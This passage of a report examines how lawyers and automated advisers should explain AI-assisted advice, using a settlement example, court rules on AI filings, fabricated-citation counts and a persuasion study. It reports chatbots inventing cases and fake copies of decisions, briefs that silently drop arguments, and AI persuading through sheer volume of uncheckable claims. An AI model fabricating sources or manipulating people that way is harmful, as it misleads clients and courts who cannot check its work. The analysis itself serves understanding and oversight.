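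Rule 1.4(b) does not specify from whose point of view an explanation must be "reasonably necessary". The ABA's definition of informed consent, in Rule 1.0(e), is closer to *Montgomery* because it covers material risks and reasonably available alternatives. Hinshaw's *Lawyers' Lawyer Newsletter* (2021), from a law firm that advises other lawyers, reads the two rules together. On that reading, a client considering a settlement should be told about its material risks and the reasonably available alternatives, much as a patient considering an operation should be.

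Unlike a patient, who can refuse the treatment her doctor recommends but usually cannot insist on another one, a client can choose either to settle or to continue the case. Her lawyer has to respect her choice, so she needs to understand both options equally well.

### A settlement offer from tool to client

In this invented example, a courier injured her knee on a restaurant's unlit stairs and is suing the owner, who offers $60,000 to settle. If she goes to trial, she will owe $18,000 in expert and court costs whether she wins or loses. The example leaves out her lawyer's fee. Her lawyer's decision-support tool recommends refusing the offer because it estimates that a trial is worth $72,000.

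Suppose he tells her only that the software values her claim at $72,000 and that he would turn the offer down. She is now in the same position as Herbert, the manager with the unexplained shortlist. The figure is also misleading, because she will never receive $72,000. The tool gave her a 60% chance of winning and assumed an award of $150,000:

0.6 × $150,000 − $18,000 = $72,000

She keeps $132,000 if she wins that award and owes $18,000 if she loses. Someone with no savings could sensibly prefer a certain $60,000 to a gamble with a 40% chance of debt. The tool's average doesn't show that risk, and only she can say how much it matters to her.

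The lawyer and the client can also find different mistakes in the estimate. The tool based the $150,000 on ten earlier awards for similar injuries. The lawyer looks them up and finds that an appeal court cut the largest from $420,000 to $120,000, which lowers the average to $120,000. When he tells the client that the 60% is based on a colleague testifying about the broken light, she says that the colleague now works for the restaurant and no longer answers her calls. Without that witness, the lawyer puts her chances at 40%.

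| What they know | Chance of winning | Award | Value of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's estimate | 60% | $150,000 | $72,000 |
| The appeal court cut one award | 60% | $120,000 | $54,000 |
| The colleague will not testify | 40% | $150,000 | $42,000 |
| Both | 40% | $120,000 | $30,000 |

Either discovery makes the offer worth more than the average result of a trial. The lawyer could make the first only because the tool listed the ten cases, and the client could make the second only because he told her what the estimate assumed. The lawyer needs sources, authorities and the tool's basis for the 60%. The client needs to know what happens if she accepts, or if she refuses and then wins or loses, how long each would take, and which facts the advice depends on. Forwarding her the ten citations without explaining them would give her more to read but wouldn't help her decide.

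### The lawyer's duty to check

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the model rules to generative AI. Lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and cannot do, and check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The opinion also tells lawyers to consult the client when a tool's output will influence a significant decision, such as when they use it to assess how a lawsuit is likely to end. The courier's lawyer should therefore tell her that he used such a tool. Knowing this would not tell her about the missing witness, so he would still owe her the explanation that Rule 1.4(b) requires.

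New York's rule on court filings, Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. It allows lawyers and parties to use AI and does not require them to disclose it. The duty to check filings is in a model rule that each court may choose to adopt, according to the New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026). Courts that adopt it require anyone who files a paper prepared with AI to carefully review it and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. By signing the paper, the filer certifies that the review took place, and a false certification can lead to sanctions.

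Part 161 would not have protected the courier, because it covers papers for a court, not advice to a client, and because the award that the appeal court cut came from a real case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a slightly stricter rule in another state, which requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. Opinion 512 covers her lawyer's advice, but it leaves him to work out how much checking is enough.

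Williams argues that he cannot work this out without knowing how often the tool fails at this kind of task, and that the rules require review but do not give that rate. The New York State Bar Association acknowledges that no independent benchmarks are available. Williams cites one study in which general-purpose models gave wrong answers to 58–82% of questions about case law, and another in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33%. Those studies date from 2024 and 2025 and tested models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about the software lawyers use today. A written policy is not enough either. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a lawyer filed invented material even though his or her firm had a policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output.

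The criticism is strongest for output like the 60% forecast. A lawyer can read every page behind it and still not know whether claims that the tool rates at 60% win about 60% of the time. The supplier could compare old forecasts with verdicts, but most claims settle first, and those that reach trial may not be typical. The criticism is weaker for citations, because a lawyer can look up each one without knowing the tool's error rate. He would have to check them even if that rate were low, because, as Williams says, one invented case in a brief is a different kind of failure from a 5% miss rate in document review.

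Software can find some of the errors in legal briefs. Williams describes a test by Liu and colleagues in which programs looked for planted errors. The programs reliably found citations to cases that did not exist, but they did not reliably notice when a brief misrepresented a real case. The program that caught the most errors, 83%, also flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

### The count of fabricated citations

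By late November 2026, courts around the world had dealt with 2,334 cases involving material invented by AI, according to a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database had 462 cases from the first quarter of the year, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and doubts that invented material was ever a major problem.

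Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It misses invented cases that nobody noticed. But the fall is probably real, because use of AI seems to have grown. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. AI-text detectors make mistakes, and judges may no longer write about every fake citation, but neither seems likely to explain the whole change.

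Other mistakes do not show up in this count. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports research by the legal AI company Harvey on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. All the cases in such a brief may exist, and a client reading it cannot tell that her best argument is missing.

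### People with no lawyer to check for them

More than 800 cases in Charlotin's database involved lawyers, but most of the people in it were representing themselves, many because they had little choice. Williams cites a 2022 finding by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that low-income Americans get too little help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems. A chatbot may be the only help available. It can make a confused complaint readable, although some judges told a Canadian legal magazine that filings had become better organised but not better argued.

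New York's model rule applies to "every attorney or party", so a tenant who drafts her own papers must certify that she has done the same review as a law firm. The court system tells its own judges and staff that general-purpose AI tools, the kind she is most likely to have, are unsuitable for legal research and writing. The penalties can also hurt her more. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Eight days earlier, a court in Maine had dismissed the complaint of a person without a lawyer who cited invented cases, and ordered that person to pay the other side's legal fees.

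Hicks lists a way to catch each kind of mistake. The tenant can use a free online search to check whether a case exists. To find out whether the case supports her point, she has to read it carefully, which is hard without legal training. To learn whether a later court overturned it, she generally needs a paid subscription. Catching a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows her and her case, and she doesn't have one. She also can't rely on the chatbot to check itself. When the court in *Mata* asked about the missing decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also invented.

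Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of legal writing by AI. The closest evidence is in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed people in Britain 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, each with an answer from either ChatGPT-4o or a lawyer. People who did not know who had written the answers were more confident about acting on the chatbot's answers (7.23 on a nine-point scale) than on the lawyers' (6.74). A second experiment gave the same result with a smaller gap. Among people who knew the source of each answer, the difference was not significant.

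Schneiders and colleagues measured willingness to act on the advice, not whether it was right, and some of the answers show why that difference matters. One homeowner's council had told him to put up a plain timber fence instead of a coloured metal one. The chatbot cited several sections of planning law and advised him to comply. The lawyer answered that a fence within the height limit needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the house is listed or in a protected area. Another question was about a ticket that a man's father had received under a "Road Traffic Offenses law". The chatbot explained what that law prohibits, while the lawyer worked out that the ticket must refer to a different Act. Newer models would probably do better on both questions. But a reader who does not know the law can't tell from the wording which answer is better, and the section numbers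 make the chatbot's answer look well researched.

### Reasons that persuade without informing

Better models may make fewer mistakes but be harder to resist when they make one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain chatted by text with an AI system or a human who argued for a political position. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than champion debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In another experiment, one of the systems raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers.

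The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 words for the debaters' replies. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, and false claims were as closely linked as true ones to a feeling of having learned a lot.

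A debtor discussing a repayment plan with a collection company's assistant is much closer to the people in the experiment than a tenant who asks a chatbot a neutral question, because nobody has instructed the tenant's chatbot to change her mind. Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, but that would not help a debtor who had already signed the plan.

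When the researchers limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as a human's, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A court or advice service could similarly limit a chatbot to a few claims at a time. But people felt they learned less from the shorter replies. It would be better to choose claims the user can check.

### What an automated investment adviser must explain

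The European Union's rules on investment advice show what such an explanation might look like. Unlike the FDA's test for medical software, which covers only advice to professionals, these rules protect ordinary customers who may know nothing about investing. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which has applied since 2018, a firm is just as responsible for the suitability of its advice when software produces it as when an employee does. The firm must ask customers about their knowledge and experience, finances and aims, including how much risk they are willing to take and how much they could afford to lose.

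The firm must then give her a report that outlines the advice and explains how it suits her, referring to those answers and to how long she wants to invest. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, adds in its guidelines that automated advisers should tell customers what part humans play in the service and that the customers' answers directly affect the recommendation.

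Suppose a woman saving to buy a house in two years types "20" by mistake, and the software recommends a fund made up mostly of shares. If she sees only "Growth fund: 92% match", she may well buy it. If she reads that the fund suits her because she will not need the money for 20 years, she can spot the mistake without knowing anything about shares or the software.

In this report's terms, the firm owes the client a justification, not an explanation of how the software works. If the software chose the fund because it earns the firm a higher fee, the firm's report to her could still give the 20 years as the reason, and everything in it about her would be accurate. She can't discover the role of the fee from that report, so she depends on the regulator to examine the firm.

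A legal chatbot could give a similar statement. Suppose the man in the debt case with two payment dates asks whether he can ignore the lawsuit because the debt is so old. A useful answer might read:

- Do not ignore it. If you do not respond by the deadline on the summons, the court may order you to pay.
- The company sued too late if your last payment was in January 2021, but in time if you also paid in May 2021.
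- Check your bank statements for both months and keep copies.
- This answer does not take account of the company's records, or of anything you signed about the debt.

He has the bank statements, so he can check the payments more easily than any lawyer could, but he still cannot check the four-year rule or its exceptions. Thousands of debtors in the same state depend on that rule, so a court or legal aid office could have a lawyer check it once, keep it up to date and take responsibility for it. Each debtor would then have to check only the facts of his own case.
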